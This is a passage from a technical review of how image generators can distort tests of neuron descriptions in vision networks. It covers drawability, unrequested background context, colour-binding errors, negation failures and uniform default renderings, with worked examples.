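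### Is an undrawable description a bad one?

Kopf and colleagues partly defend the low scores. They argue that the difficulty with abstract concepts also reflects the quality of the descriptions, because people should be able to understand a description. If this argument holds, descriptions that can't be drawn should score low.

A low score does no harm when MILAN's phrase is something like "similar patterns" or "nothing", because a reader learns little about a unit from either. "Similar patterns" doesn't specify which patterns, so nobody could use it to sort photographs into those that should activate the unit and those that shouldn't.

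A description can be clear enough to sort photographs by but too vague to draw from. Most people could easily point to the "white areas" in a photograph of a street, and they would largely agree with each other. Sorting photographs by this description takes only a yes or a no for each one. Drawing an image from it means deciding what is white, how large it is and what surrounds it, none of which the description mentions.

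White areas seem to be hard for image generators to draw, even when the prompt says where they belong. In one example from Bohacek and colleagues, the caption called for solid white on a document, and all four generators they tested failed to produce it. They didn't test SDXL, the generator behind the MILAN scores. Still, it is hard to blame the failure on an unclear concept, since people understand what a white page is.

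"Screwdriver" would be an excellent description of a unit that responds to screwdrivers, even though SDXL Turbo has trouble drawing them. If drawability were part of a description's quality, the verdict would also change with the software. "Pan" would be a good description for a tester who uses PixArt and a worse one for a tester who uses Kandinsky, which left out the pan that PixArt drew, even though the unit and the word are the same. A better generator can't make a description easier to understand, so Kopf and colleagues partly concede that drawability is separate from a description's quality when they suggest that more sophisticated or specialised generators might help.

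They also note in an appendix that an abstract description such as "a round object" may tell us more about a unit than "a tennis ball", particularly if the network will see many kinds of images. A test that rewards whatever is easiest to picture will tend to score "a tennis ball" higher.

Abstract descriptions don't always fail, either. For one unit in the comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, CLIP-Dissect's label "green" had an AUC of 0.94, close to the 0.99 for LINE's "rapeseed". The generator presumably filled in leaves or fields, which may have been what activated the unit. So how abstract a description is doesn't reliably predict whether a generator can draw it.

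The defence justifies only the requirement that people can apply the description. Researchers can test this directly by giving several people the same photographs and checking whether they agree on which ones fit. A description that fails this check is poor. If it passes but the generator still can't draw it, the generated-image test is inconclusive, and a score of 0.5 shouldn't count against the description.

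### Searches that drift towards what the generator can draw

When CoSy evaluates a finished description, a badly drawn concept lowers that description's score. If a method uses the same kind of score to search for a description, the error also affects which description it produces.

LINE ranks descriptions by mean activation, which mixes correct and failed images in the same way as AUC and MAD. Suppose two descriptions fit a unit equally well, with a mean activation of 1.5 on correct images and 0.1 on failed ones. If 90% of the first description's images are correct (q = 0.9), its mean activation is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.36. If only 30% of the second's are correct (q = 0.3), its mean activation is 0.52. A wrong description that is easy to draw and has a mean activation of 0.8 would outrank the second one. Each new candidate gives the search another chance to find a description that ranks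 highest because it is easy to draw.

When a good description is badly drawn, its low score also steers later proposals away from it, because the language model receives the scores and is instructed to stay close to the best descriptions so far. Proposing the same words again doesn't help, because LINE always uses the same random seeds for the same description. In the "weightlifting" trace, the repeated proposals "dumbbell" and "barbell" got exactly their old scores.

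Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may miss concepts that the generator fails to draw, or rank them too low, and that this can skew the final descriptions. They add that such failures are easy to detect because LINE keeps every image. This is true for a single unit, but a full run scores up to 21 descriptions with five images each, so checking 100 units can mean looking at about 10,000 images.

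Their results contain a hint of this drift. They compared the full search with a version that skips the ten rounds and takes the best name from the starting list. Across six networks, the search raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and the average MAD from 3.01 to 3.71. On photographs, the average correlation between activations and descriptions barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.047, and it was lower with the search on three of the six networks.

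Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the gap to their scoring rule, which they designed to match AUC and MAD and has little to do with the correlation. That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because a rule of this kind can favour a description for several reasons. The winning descriptions may be easier to draw or too narrow, or their images may contain something else that excites the unit. Counting the correct images for winning and losing descriptions would show how much of the gain came from ease of drawing.

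## What happens when the generator adds things nobody asked for?

An image can show what the prompt names and still mislead a tester. A picture of a boat on a lake is correct for the prompt "boat", but the unit receives the whole image, including the lake.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, define an "object hallucination" as any object in the image that the prompt doesn't name, such as a rider when the prompt is "a horse" or oranges when it is "a bowl of apples". Generators also add relations, so "a man and a dog" may always produce a man walking a dog on a leash. Kasaei and Rohban argue that current benchmarks overlook these additions because they check only whether the requested things are there.

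Defining an addition as anything the prompt didn't mention is too broad for a neuron test, since a picture of a boat needs a setting and almost any setting contains something unmentioned. An addition distorts the score only if it changes the neuron's activation and appears more or less often in the generated images than in the control images.

### Why "boat" brings water

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and captions are short. *DOS* (2025), which presents a method for prompts with several objects, analyzes captions from a collection that probably overlaps with generators' training data. It reports that over 63% of them contain fewer than three noun phrases.

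Suppose a photograph of a boat on a lake has the caption "fishing boat for sale". To reproduce the photograph, the generator has to draw the lake too, and only the words "fishing boat" hint at it. After training on many such examples, the generator draws water whenever a prompt contains "boat". This is reasonable, because people tend to mention a boat's surroundings when they are unusual, so a caption that says only "boat" probably belongs to a picture with water in it.

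*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that "a duck" almost always produces a water background, and that "a polar bear" appears in snow. The paper also examines attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a prompt influences each region of the image. For "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth and also a moon. "Dragon" influenced flames, even when the prompt didn't mention fire.

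The networks that researchers test have learned from similar photographs, so their units may rely on the same context. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how much recognition models depend on an object's usual company. They first scored every pair of the 80 object types in COCO by how often the two appear in the same photograph, using normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

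$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

Here p(x) is the share of photographs that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two are independent, 1 if they only ever appear together, and −1 if they never do. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, 50 show a boat, 200 show water and 45 show both. We would expect 10 to show both by chance, so the NPMI is log(45/10) / −log(0.045), or about 0.49.

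Gairola and colleagues then compared photographs of an object among its typical neighbours with photographs of it among atypical ones. All five kinds of recognition model did worse with atypical neighbours, by 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. The gap was smaller for larger models but didn't disappear. These results make it likely that some units that seem to detect an object partly detect its surroundings, although the scores are for whole models and don't measure what any single unit responds to.

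Boats usually appear on water, so the boats in a water unit's top photographs can lead a program to label the unit "boat". When asked for boats, the generator draws them on water for the same reason, and the unit responds to the water even though the label is wrong. The test is therefore least likely to expose a wrong description when that description names something that usually accompanies the right one.

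### Measuring unrequested context

How much unrequested context a study finds depends on what it compares the generated images with. Kasaei and Rohban compare them with the prompt, so any lake behind a boat is an addition if the prompt doesn't mention it. Bohacek and colleagues compare them with the original photographs, so a lake would count only if the generators overrepresented lakes.

A neuron test depends on how much more often an unrequested feature appears in the generated images than in the control images, which neither comparison quite measures. If 90% of photographed boats and 90% of generated boats are on water, the generator has matched the photographs exactly, and Bohacek and colleagues' method would find no exaggeration. But if only 10% of the control images show water, a water unit will still respond far more to the generated boats than to the controls.

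Testers also have to know which additions to look for. *CUPID* (2024), a tool for exploring large sets of images from one prompt, detects the objects in each image and calculates which ones tend to occur together. In one set, the generator had added trees, mountains and a harbour. In another, large teddy bears appeared in front of windows surprisingly often. Few testers would think to check for windows when the prompt mentions a teddy bear, although most would think of water when it mentions a boat.

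Asking for a plain scene doesn't fully solve the problem. Gairola and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to build a set of artificial scenes, some with typical neighbours and some with atypical ones. Their pilot images had cropped objects and clutter that the prompt hadn't mentioned, so they asked for minimalist scenes with every object fully visible. They still needed automatic checks to reject images with unintended objects, and only 44.6% of the scenes entered the final set. This figure doesn't measure how often unrequested context appears, because they also removed scenes with missing objects and cut some groups down to equal sizes, but it gives an idea of how many images a careful tester may have to discard.

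### A water unit passes the test for "boat"

Suppose that a unit responds only to open water, and that images of open water have an AUC of 0.98 against the controls. Images without water score about 0.5. If 95% of the images for "boat" show a boat on open water, the formula for mixed images gives the description "boat" an AUC of

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.956$$

Every image shows a boat, so q is 1, and a tester who checks only for boats will find nothing wrong.

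Testing "water" as a rival description may not help. If all of its images show open water, "water" scores 0.98, slightly more than "boat". But the prompt is for a close-up of water, so some of the images may show a glass or a few drops. If these make up a tenth of the images and the unit doesn't respond to them, "water" scores 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932, and the wrong description, "boat", scores higher.

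More images from the same prompt don't help either. Suppose the unit's activation is 1 when an image contains water and 0 when it doesn't, and the generator adds water to 95% of its boat images. The expected mean activation is 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 50 images and 0.003 for 5,000. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the mean activation on this generator's boat images, but about the same proportion of its images contain water.

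Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, found a similar pattern in a related task. They studied concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that distinguish images of a concept from random images. For each of 41 concepts, such as "striped", "water" and "steeple", they made 200 images with each of three generators and collected 50 to 120 real ones. They then calculated concept vectors from separate halves of each collection and from smaller samples.

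Vectors from two samples of generated images were more similar to each other than vectors from two equally large samples of real images, at every sample size. But the generated and real vectors were only partly similar, with an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) of 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. So a result can be very stable across generated samples and still differ from the result on photographs. Unrequested context may contribute to the difference, but so may texture, style and lack of variety. The prompt for objects also encouraged some context by including the phrase "in its natural setting".

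Changing the generator is better than adding images, but it won't remove a habit that generators share. Any generator trained on ordinary photographs, for example, will probably add water when asked for a boat. The four generators in the search by Bohacek and colleagues, all trained on LAION-5B, seemed to exaggerate some of the same concepts.

### Varying the boat and the water separately

To separate two things that usually occur together, a tester can vary them independently. This is called a crossed design, and for boats and water it needs four groups of images: both, only the boat, only the water, and neither. The tester then calculates how much the activation changes, on average, when the boat appears and when the water appears:

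$$\text{boat effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{both} - \text{water only}) + (\text{boat only} - \text{neither})\big]$$

$$\text{water effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{both} - \text{boat only}) + (\text{water only} - \text{neither})\big]$$

In the earlier example, the unit gives 1 for an image with water and 0 for one without. The generator draws three of the groups correctly, but 40% of its images for "boat without water" contain water.

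| Requested content | Mean activation, all images correct | Mean activation, 40% of dry boats have water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat and water | 1 | 1 |
| Boat without water | 0 | 0.4 |
| Water without a boat | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Boat effect** | **0** | **0.2** |
| **Water effect** | **1** | **0.8** |

With correct images, the design correctly gives a boat effect of 0 and a water effect of 1. With the leaked water, the boat effect becomes ½[(1 − 1) + (0.4 − 0)] = 0.2, although the unit doesn't respond to boats. The water effect falls to ½[(1 − 0.4) + (1 − 0)] = 0.8.

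A significance test would not catch this. With 50 images per group, the standard error of the boat effect is about 0.035, so the false effect of 0.2 is nearly six standard errors from zero.

The leak also creates a false interaction. When the prompt asks for water, adding a boat changes nothing, but when it doesn't, a boat appears to raise the activation by 0.4. A tester could easily conclude that the unit detects water and, more weakly, boats on dry land. The individual activations don't rule this out, because 40% of the images prompted with a boat but no water have an activation of 1 and the rest have 0, which is also what we would see if the unit responded to 40% of boat types. We can distinguish the two explanations only by checking what the images contain, and a later section shows how to use labels of that content to correct the estimates.

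Whether a leak matters depends on the unit. Water in the dry group would not affect a unit that responds only to boats, and the design would correctly give that unit a boat effect of 1. Boats in the images of empty lakes would affect it, however. The tester doesn't know in advance what the unit responds to, so both groups need checking.

Even with the leak, the crossed design is far better than the simple test. It estimates water's effect as four times the boat's, whereas the simple test gives "boat" an AUC of 0.956 and does not show that water is involved.

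### Why water returns to the dry boat

In the example, the leak affects only the "boat without water" group. We should expect it there in practice too, because the scene is unusual and the prompt contains the word "water".

Huberman and colleagues call the problem with unusual scenes a contextual contradiction. It arises when the generator associates one part of the prompt with something that another part rules out. For example, "a butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower. The hive is compatible with the butterfly but not with the flower that the generator associates with butterflies. A boat in a dry place is a similar case.

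Such errors are hard to repair because of how these generators work. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. The early steps fix the layout, and the later ones add detail but can't undo that layout. When Huberman and colleagues asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the early steps produced a night scene with a moon. With a boat, the generator may likewise produce a flat expanse of water before the boat has any detail.

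Using "without" adds a second difficulty because the prompt then names the thing that should be absent. The next section discusses negation as a language problem. An experiment by Koh, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content*, shows how negation affects unrequested context. They picked ten prompts for which Stable Diffusion kept adding the same content, such as a pillow for "a photo of a bed" and a moustache for Charlie Chaplin. They generated 100 images per prompt and used an object detector to score the unwanted content.

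| Method | Detector score for the unwanted content |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.314 |
| Negative prompt | 0.265 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt, with "without …" in the prompt | 0.392 |
| SuppressEOT, with "without …" in the prompt | 0.389 |
| Koh and colleagues' own method | 0.113 |

Both methods that put "without" in the prompt had higher scores than the original prompt, even though both also intervene in the generator to weaken the unwanted content. The comparison doesn't include a plain "without" prompt, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the wording. A negative prompt, a separate text that the generator steers away from, lowered the score by only about a sixth. The scores aren't shares of images. The ten prompts were chosen as hard cases, and boats and water are probably a hard case too.

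Deleting the unwanted word from the generator's internal version of the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. The generator works from a list of vectors, one for each piece of the text plus some that mark its end. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (2024) traces the failure to these end markers, which still carry the meaning of the deleted word. Koh and colleagues had more success subtracting the unwanted content from the vector for the main word, for instance taking "glasses" out of "Steve Jobs". In a neuron test, however, subtracting "water" from "boat" may also change the boat, so the tester would have to check for that.

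### Putting the boat somewhere else

A tester can avoid the word "water" by naming a different place, as in "a boat on a trailer in a car park". Some real photographs show boats on trailers, and their captions are likely to mention the trailer, so the generator was probably trained on examples. This prompt also specifies what should be under the boat. "Boat without water" doesn't, and the generator usually puts water there.

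A positive description of where an object is isn't enough to keep the generator from adding other things. Given "A butterfly is in a bee's hive", it still puts the butterfly on a flower. The prompt has to name a place where the object often appears in photographs.

Putting the boat in a car park also adds tarmac, wheels and probably cars to the image. If the unit responds to wheels, the images of boats on trailers will activate it, and the tester will wrongly attribute the activation to the boat. The kinds of boat also change, because people tow dinghies and small motorboats but not ferries. Some of the water may even reappear, since people often photograph boat trailers on a slipway.

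*ContextBias* (2026) gives some evidence that a new setting brings standard details of its own. It scores how strongly images of people in particular roles concentrate on the same few attributes. When the people were placed in an unrelated setting, the score rose from 0.430 to 0.524 for scene attributes and from 0.251 to 0.309 for objects. If generators treated role and setting as independent, the unrelated setting should have diluted the usual details and lowered the scores. These images show people rather than boats, but a car park could easily add standard details in the same way.

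A matching image without the boat removes part of this problem. The tester can compare "a boat on a trailer in a car park" with "an empty trailer in a car park", and a boat on a lake with an empty lake. Wheels and tarmac then appear in both car park images, so they mostly cancel out when the tester measures the effect of the boat. They can still distort the measured effect of water, because measuring it means comparing lakes with car parks, which differ in many other ways. Using several dry places, such as a workshop, a lawn and a museum hall, makes it less likely that one accidental detail produces the result.

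Huberman and colleagues draw scenes that the generator tends to get wrong by using a substitute prompt for the early steps and switching to the real one later. For the midday scene, they began with a dog and a bird and then changed them to a wolf and a bat, which kept the daylight. But the substitute has to fit. When they began with an animal that doesn't fly, the generator drew a sitting wolf with bat wings. A tester who uses this method will get some images of boats out of water, but will also need to check for mixed-up objects like that wolf.

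### Removing the concept from a photograph

Image editing seems to avoid this problem. The tester takes a real photograph that activates the unit, has a model remove the object named in the description, and measures how far the activation falls. If the rest of the photograph stays the same, the fall must be due to removing the object.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this with labels that LINE had produced for a ResNet50 trained on scenes. They instructed the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 to remove the concept named in each label from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to almost zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of its unit.

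A fall to almost zero is good evidence that something in the removed region affects the unit, but it doesn't show that the label names the right thing. A steam train usually comes with smoke, and an editor that removes the train may remove the smoke too. Koh and colleagues saw a similar error with another editing method, Inst-Inpaint, which removed an entire camera when they wanted only the lens removed.

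Other edits failed more obviously. For units 168 and 1099, the editor only partly removed the concept from some of the photographs. For unit 489, it altered unrelated features, and one of six edited photographs activated the unit more than the original had. The edited images also sometimes had a different resolution from the originals. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that this could artificially lower activations when they edited larger numbers of images.

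An incomplete removal makes a correct label look wrong, because the activation stays high. A change in resolution can make a wrong label look right, because the activation falls even if the removed object was irrelevant. The average activation could fall by 20% because the label is right and the editor removed the object from only one photograph in five, or because the label is wrong and the new resolution lowers every activation by a fifth. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell a wrong label from a bad edit, and recommend checking the images by hand.

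Astolfi and colleagues tried to validate their edits without such a check. They used GPT-Image-1 to remove concepts from photographs of related classes, such as grass from pictures of golf balls. They then compared the fall in the concept's estimated importance to the classifier with the fall in the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The two falls had a rank correlation of 0.656, which they take as support for the removals. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because an edit that damages the whole photograph could lower both numbers.

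Some removals have no correct result. One of Astolfi and colleagues' edits was meant to remove the roundness of a golf ball, which can't be done without changing the rest of the ball. Removing the water from under a boat is a milder case, because the editor has to put something else beneath the hull and the unit may respond to that.

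## What happens when a description has several parts?

Some units respond to a combination of concepts, so their descriptions have several parts, such as "red car", "hand holding a ball" or "dog AND NOT grass". A generator can draw every part and still combine them wrongly. Given the prompt "a red car and a blue house", for example, it might draw a blue car beside a red house. That image contains all the right colours and objects, but it would leave a red-car unit inactive.

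### How a colour reaches the wrong object

Inside a generator, a network called a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. For "a red car and a blue house", these vectors have to record that the car is red and the house is blue. SDXL's encoders come from models like CLIP, which learned to match whole captions with whole images. Few captions differ only in which object has which colour, so an encoder can match most of them just by recording which words occur. It may then produce very similar vectors for "a blue car and a red house".

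The vectors influence the image through cross-attention. At each step of removing noise, the model compares every position in the image with every word's vector and gives the most weight to the words that match best. A word's weights across all positions form its attention map. "Red" should have high weights where "car" does, but nothing forces the two maps to overlap. If the map for "red" spreads over the house, the house turns red.

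*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) connects this error with another one, in which the generator leaves out an object altogether. If a prompt asks for a blue cat and the generator neglects the cat, "blue" has no cat to attach to. The paper's remedy is to strengthen the most neglected object while the image is forming. *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model* (2024), which builds on this method, gives the quantity that the method reduces at each step:

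$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\big(1 - \max(\text{smoothed attention map of } s)\big)$$

Here s runs over the objects in the prompt. If the highest value in the map for "car" is 0.8 and the highest for "house" is 0.3, the two losses are 0.2 and 0.7. The method then adjusts the half-finished image to strengthen the house. The formula doesn't include the map for "red", so the method improves colours only indirectly, by making sure each colour's object exists.

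Image generators have improved at colours and other attributes. In the human judgments that Kamath and colleagues collected, Qwen-Image got about twice as many attributes right as SDXL. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2025) argues that attention is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic because its weights are continuous, but this progress makes that claim look too strong. SDXL, the usual generator in neuron tests, still makes binding errors often enough to change the results.

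### Swapping the colours

Suppose a unit is described as "red car" but responds to anything red, and a fifth of the control photographs contain something red that activates it about as much as a red car does. A generated red car then activates the unit more than the other four fifths of the controls do, and more than about half of the red ones, so the AUC is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90. That looks like a good score next to those of the three rival methods in the comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, which averaged between 0.76 and 0.84.

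A swap test can expose this mistake. It compares images of "a red car and a blue house" with images of "a blue car and a red house". Both sets should contain the same objects and colours, and probably the same kind of street, so most unrequested context cancels out.

Let a be the unit's mean activation on correct images for the first prompt and b its mean on correct images for the second. If the generator swaps the colours with probability e under both prompts, the measured means are

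$$\text{first prompt} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b, \qquad \text{second prompt} = (1-e)\,b + e\,a$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{measured difference} = (1-2e)(a-b)$$

With e = 0.3, 40% of the true difference remains. At e = 0.5 the difference disappears, and above 0.5 its sign reverses, so a unit that responds to red cars appears to prefer blue ones. The table shows three units, each with an activation of 1 for what it responds to and 0 otherwise.

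| Unit responds to | Mean on "red car" images | Swap difference, no errors | Swap difference, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cars only | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Anything red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any car | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The plain test can't separate the three units, at least by their mean activation. The swap test can, but errors make the red-car unit look more like the other two. A tester who sees a small difference may conclude that the unit's activation hardly depends on the combination. Detecting a difference that has shrunk to 40% of its true size takes at least six times as many images (1 / 0.4² = 6.25), and even then the tester will underestimate the true difference.

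The two swap rates can differ. Red-brick houses are more common than blue houses, for example, so the generator may get the first prompt wrong more often. If the rates are e₁ and e₂, the factor becomes 1 − e₁ − e₂.

Generators also make both objects red, or leave one out. For a red-car unit like the one in the table, the measured difference is the share of red cars under the first prompt minus the share under the second. Benchmarks usually report only how often both objects and both colours are right, so we can't tell from them how many of the failures are swaps.

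A unit that responds to blue houses would also show a swap difference of 1, because the house changes along with the car. But it would fail the plain test for "red car", so the tester needs both tests. The tester can also draw one object at a time: a red car, a blue car, a red house and a blue house. Only the first should activate a red-car unit. SDXL makes far fewer mistakes with one coloured object than with two, so this test is probably more reliable.

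### Relations and counts

"Hand holding a ball" requires a relation between two objects. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* gives the example of "a blue cube on a red sphere", which requires a cube c and a sphere s such that c is blue, s is red and c is on s. Generators often meet the conditions on each object but fail the last one, which relates the two.

In *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) measured how often OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 depicted relations between objects correctly. They combined seven physical relations, such as "in", "under" and "tied to", with everyday objects to make 35 prompts, and generated 18 images for each. People then clicked on the images that matched the prompt. On average, 45% of participants reported a match. The older DALL·E 2 scored 16.9% on similar prompts. It scored about 22% when Conwell and Ullman (2022), in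 *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, included social relations such as helping.

Results for more recent generators are no better, although the prompts and scoring differ. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven set-ups, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. When the prompt placed one object close to or far from another, 45.8% of images passed. When it placed one in front of or behind another, 41.7% did. An image also failed if an object was missing or appeared too many times.

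DALL·E 3 may get some prompts right because they describe the usual arrangement of the objects they name. Conwell and colleagues found that its images matched prompts better when the prompts' phrases were more common in books, with a rank correlation of 0.43. This is consistent with a generator that draws the usual arrangement and is little affected by the one stated in the prompt.

Such a habit is particularly damaging in a swap test. If the generator always draws the spoon on top of the potato, its images for "a spoon on a potato" are all correct and its images for "a potato on a spoon" are all wrong. The factor is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the difference vanishes. A tester who compares "a hand holding a ball" with "a hand beside a ball" has the same problem if the generator puts the ball in the hand both times.

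Generators also get counts wrong, especially above three in the experiments by Conwell and colleagues. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports that accuracy falls quickly with each successive number, and that generators also handle "few" and zero poorly. When a prompt has several objects, the generator can apply a number to the wrong one, just as it can with a colour. If most wrong counts are close to the requested number, a tester can still learn something by comparing "one dog" with "six dogs", but much less by comparing "three dogs" with "four dogs", because those two sets of images would overlap in the number of dogs they show.

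### Why "no grass" can produce grass

Captions mostly describe what a picture contains. Vatsa and colleagues report that explicit negations are almost completely absent from training data. A caption with the word "grass" therefore nearly always accompanies a picture with grass in it, and a generator learns to draw grass when the word appears in a prompt. "Grass" also has its own cross-attention map, which can add grass to the image. The word "no" would have to cancel that effect, but the training data contains few examples from which the generator could learn to do this.

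Conwell and colleagues prompted DALL·E 3 with "something that is not a" followed by the name of an everyday thing, such as a potato or frog. Participants said the image matched the prompt only 12.3% of the time. When ChatGPT rewrote the prompts first, the figure rose to 40.7%. About 13% of the rewrites replaced the unwanted thing with something else, such as an apple for a potato, and the researchers expect these rewrites to almost always work. Another 71% kept the unwanted word and added suggestions, which often left the unwanted thing in the image.

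Later generators still often draw things that the prompt says are absent. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts such as "An ambulance is on the road" and "There is not an ambulance on the road". Human raters looked at images from Qwen-Image and a small version of FLUX.2 for 300 pairs. The supposedly absent content was visible in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts. The raters often disagreed, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it would have to be far lower for a neuron test to work. At the measured rate, even if every positive prompt succeeded, comparing the two sets of images would preserve only about 13% of the true difference in a unit's activation.

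Gautam and colleagues also compute an automatic score, which is the estimated presence of the content under the positive prompt minus its estimated presence under the negated one. A perfect generator would score 1, but FLUX.2 scored 0.04 and the commercial GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.09. These values probably exaggerate the failure, since the automatic labels agreed poorly with the raters' labels and counted far fewer successes. The score is more useful for comparing phrasings. Opposites such as "dirty" for "clean" worked better than "no" or "not" in all three openly available generators, although they still scored low.

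Naming a colour in order to exclude it can make that colour more likely to appear. In the experiments by Elfatairy and colleagues, 85.0% of images passed for prompts like "a red cup", but only 31.3% passed for prompts like "a non-red cup". Most cups aren't red, so the prompt "a cup" would probably produce more non-red cups than "a non-red cup" does, though the benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

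Changing the text encoder alone seems to help little. Elfatairy and colleagues tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an encoder trained to represent negation, and overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also used different guidance settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

If a text-to-image model fails to apply a negation, a neuron test can score a wrong description higher than a right one. Suppose that 80% of the images generated for "dog AND NOT grass" show a dog on grass, and that images have an AUC of 0.98 if they activate the unit being tested and 0.5 if they don't. For a unit that responds to dogs except on grass, the description is right but scores only 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. For a unit that responds to dogs only on grass, the same description is wrong but scores 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.88.

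### Descriptions built with AND, OR and NOT

Some methods produce such descriptions automatically. INVERT can join several dataset labels into a logical formula, and it searches for the formula with the highest AUC on labelled photographs. A program can check exactly whether a photograph's labels satisfy the formula. A test that uses generated images has to turn the formula into a prompt, and the image generator may not follow the logical operators.

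OR is a special case because no single image can express it. "Dog OR cat" is true of a picture of a dog, a cat or both, so a fair test needs a mixture of images. Generators tend to put everything in one picture. Conwell and colleagues noticed that when rewritten prompts suggested one thing "or" another, DALL·E 3 drew all the suggestions together.

Drawing both parts of an "OR" description in the same image raises the scores of descriptions that are only half right. Suppose a unit responds to dogs but not to cats. If every image for "dog OR cat" contains both animals, the description scores 0.98, the same as "dog". If half of the images show only a dog and half only a cat, it scores 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74.

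Zaigrajew and colleagues compared descriptions with one and three parts. For INVERT-3, they let INVERT combine up to three labels and replaced the logical symbols with words such as OR. For LINE-3, they used AND to join the three highest-scoring descriptions from LINE's search. The table gives averages over six networks.

| Descriptions | AUC | MAD | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
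| INVERT, one part | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| INVERT-3 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.051 |
| LINE, one part | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE-3 | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |

Descriptions with three parts score higher on average than single descriptions, but not in every case. On the network DINOv3, LINE's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.92 with three parts. Zaigrajew and colleagues kept the single description as their main method because combined descriptions can be too complicated or consist of synonyms.

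The higher AUCs don't show that the logic is right. For the "weightlifting" unit, LINE-3 would join "weightlifting", "pool table" and "dumbbell". Each of these activated the unit when drawn alone, so OR would describe the results better than AND. But a prompt with all three gives the generator three chances to draw something that activates the unit. If each part appears in 70% of images, independently of the others, at least one appears in 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of them. This could raise the score whichever operator joins the parts.

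The correlations are better evidence for the extra labels because they use photographs and don't depend on a generator's output. But they provide little evidence about the operators, because SigLIP, the model that estimates how well a description fits each photograph, may well give "dog AND cat" and "dog OR cat" nearly the same values. SigLIP compares images and text much as CLIP does, and Elfatairy and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP-type models perform near chance on captions with negations.

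Changing only the operator would be a simple check. If "dog AND cat", "dog OR cat" and "dog, cat" all score the same, the test measured only the labels.

Longer formulas are also harder to draw. In *NegT2IBench*, a compressed version of FLUX.2-dev passed 76.3% of the time with one positive requirement and 42.6% with one negated requirement. If requirements succeeded independently, a prompt with two of each would pass 0.763² × 0.426² = 10.6% of the time, but the actual rate was 6.4%. Most of the drop therefore comes from having more requirements that can each fail, though the requirements also seem to interfere with each other.

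A tester can avoid much of this by working out what the formula predicts and drawing each case separately:

| Formula | Images that should activate the unit | Images that should not |
|---|---|---|
| dog AND cat | A dog with a cat | A dog alone; a cat alone |
| dog OR cat | A dog alone; a cat alone; both | Neither animal |
| dog AND NOT grass | A dog on a sofa; a dog on sand | A dog on grass; an empty sofa |

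None of these prompts needs a logical operator or a "not". The separate scores also show which part of a formula fails, for example when images of cats never activate the unit.

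## What happens when every image looks alike?

The prompt "refrigerator" doesn't specify a colour, so the generator has to supply one. *DIMCIM* (2025), a benchmark for variety in generated images, reports that the generator LDM 2.1 can draw coloured refrigerators on request but hardly varies their colour otherwise. A generator's default rendering of a concept is the typical look it produces when the prompt leaves the details open. This can include a particular viewpoint, background, style, region of the world or kind of person.

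Checking each image against the prompt doesn't reveal this problem. If all 50 images show the same white refrigerator from the front, every one is correct and q is 1.

### The default person

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) examined what image generators produce when the prompt asks only for a person. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT-Image-1.5 each produced 400 images per prompt, 3,200 in all, and a face-analysis program estimated the race, gender and age of the person in each image.

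The program classified 96.4% of the people as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images. Balestrio treats these labels as consistent estimates rather than the truth. Separate measurements of skin colour support them for GPT-Image-1.5, where nearly 90% of the faces fell into the two lightest of six skin types. Gemini's faces varied more in skin colour, so the race labels may make its images look more uniform than they are.

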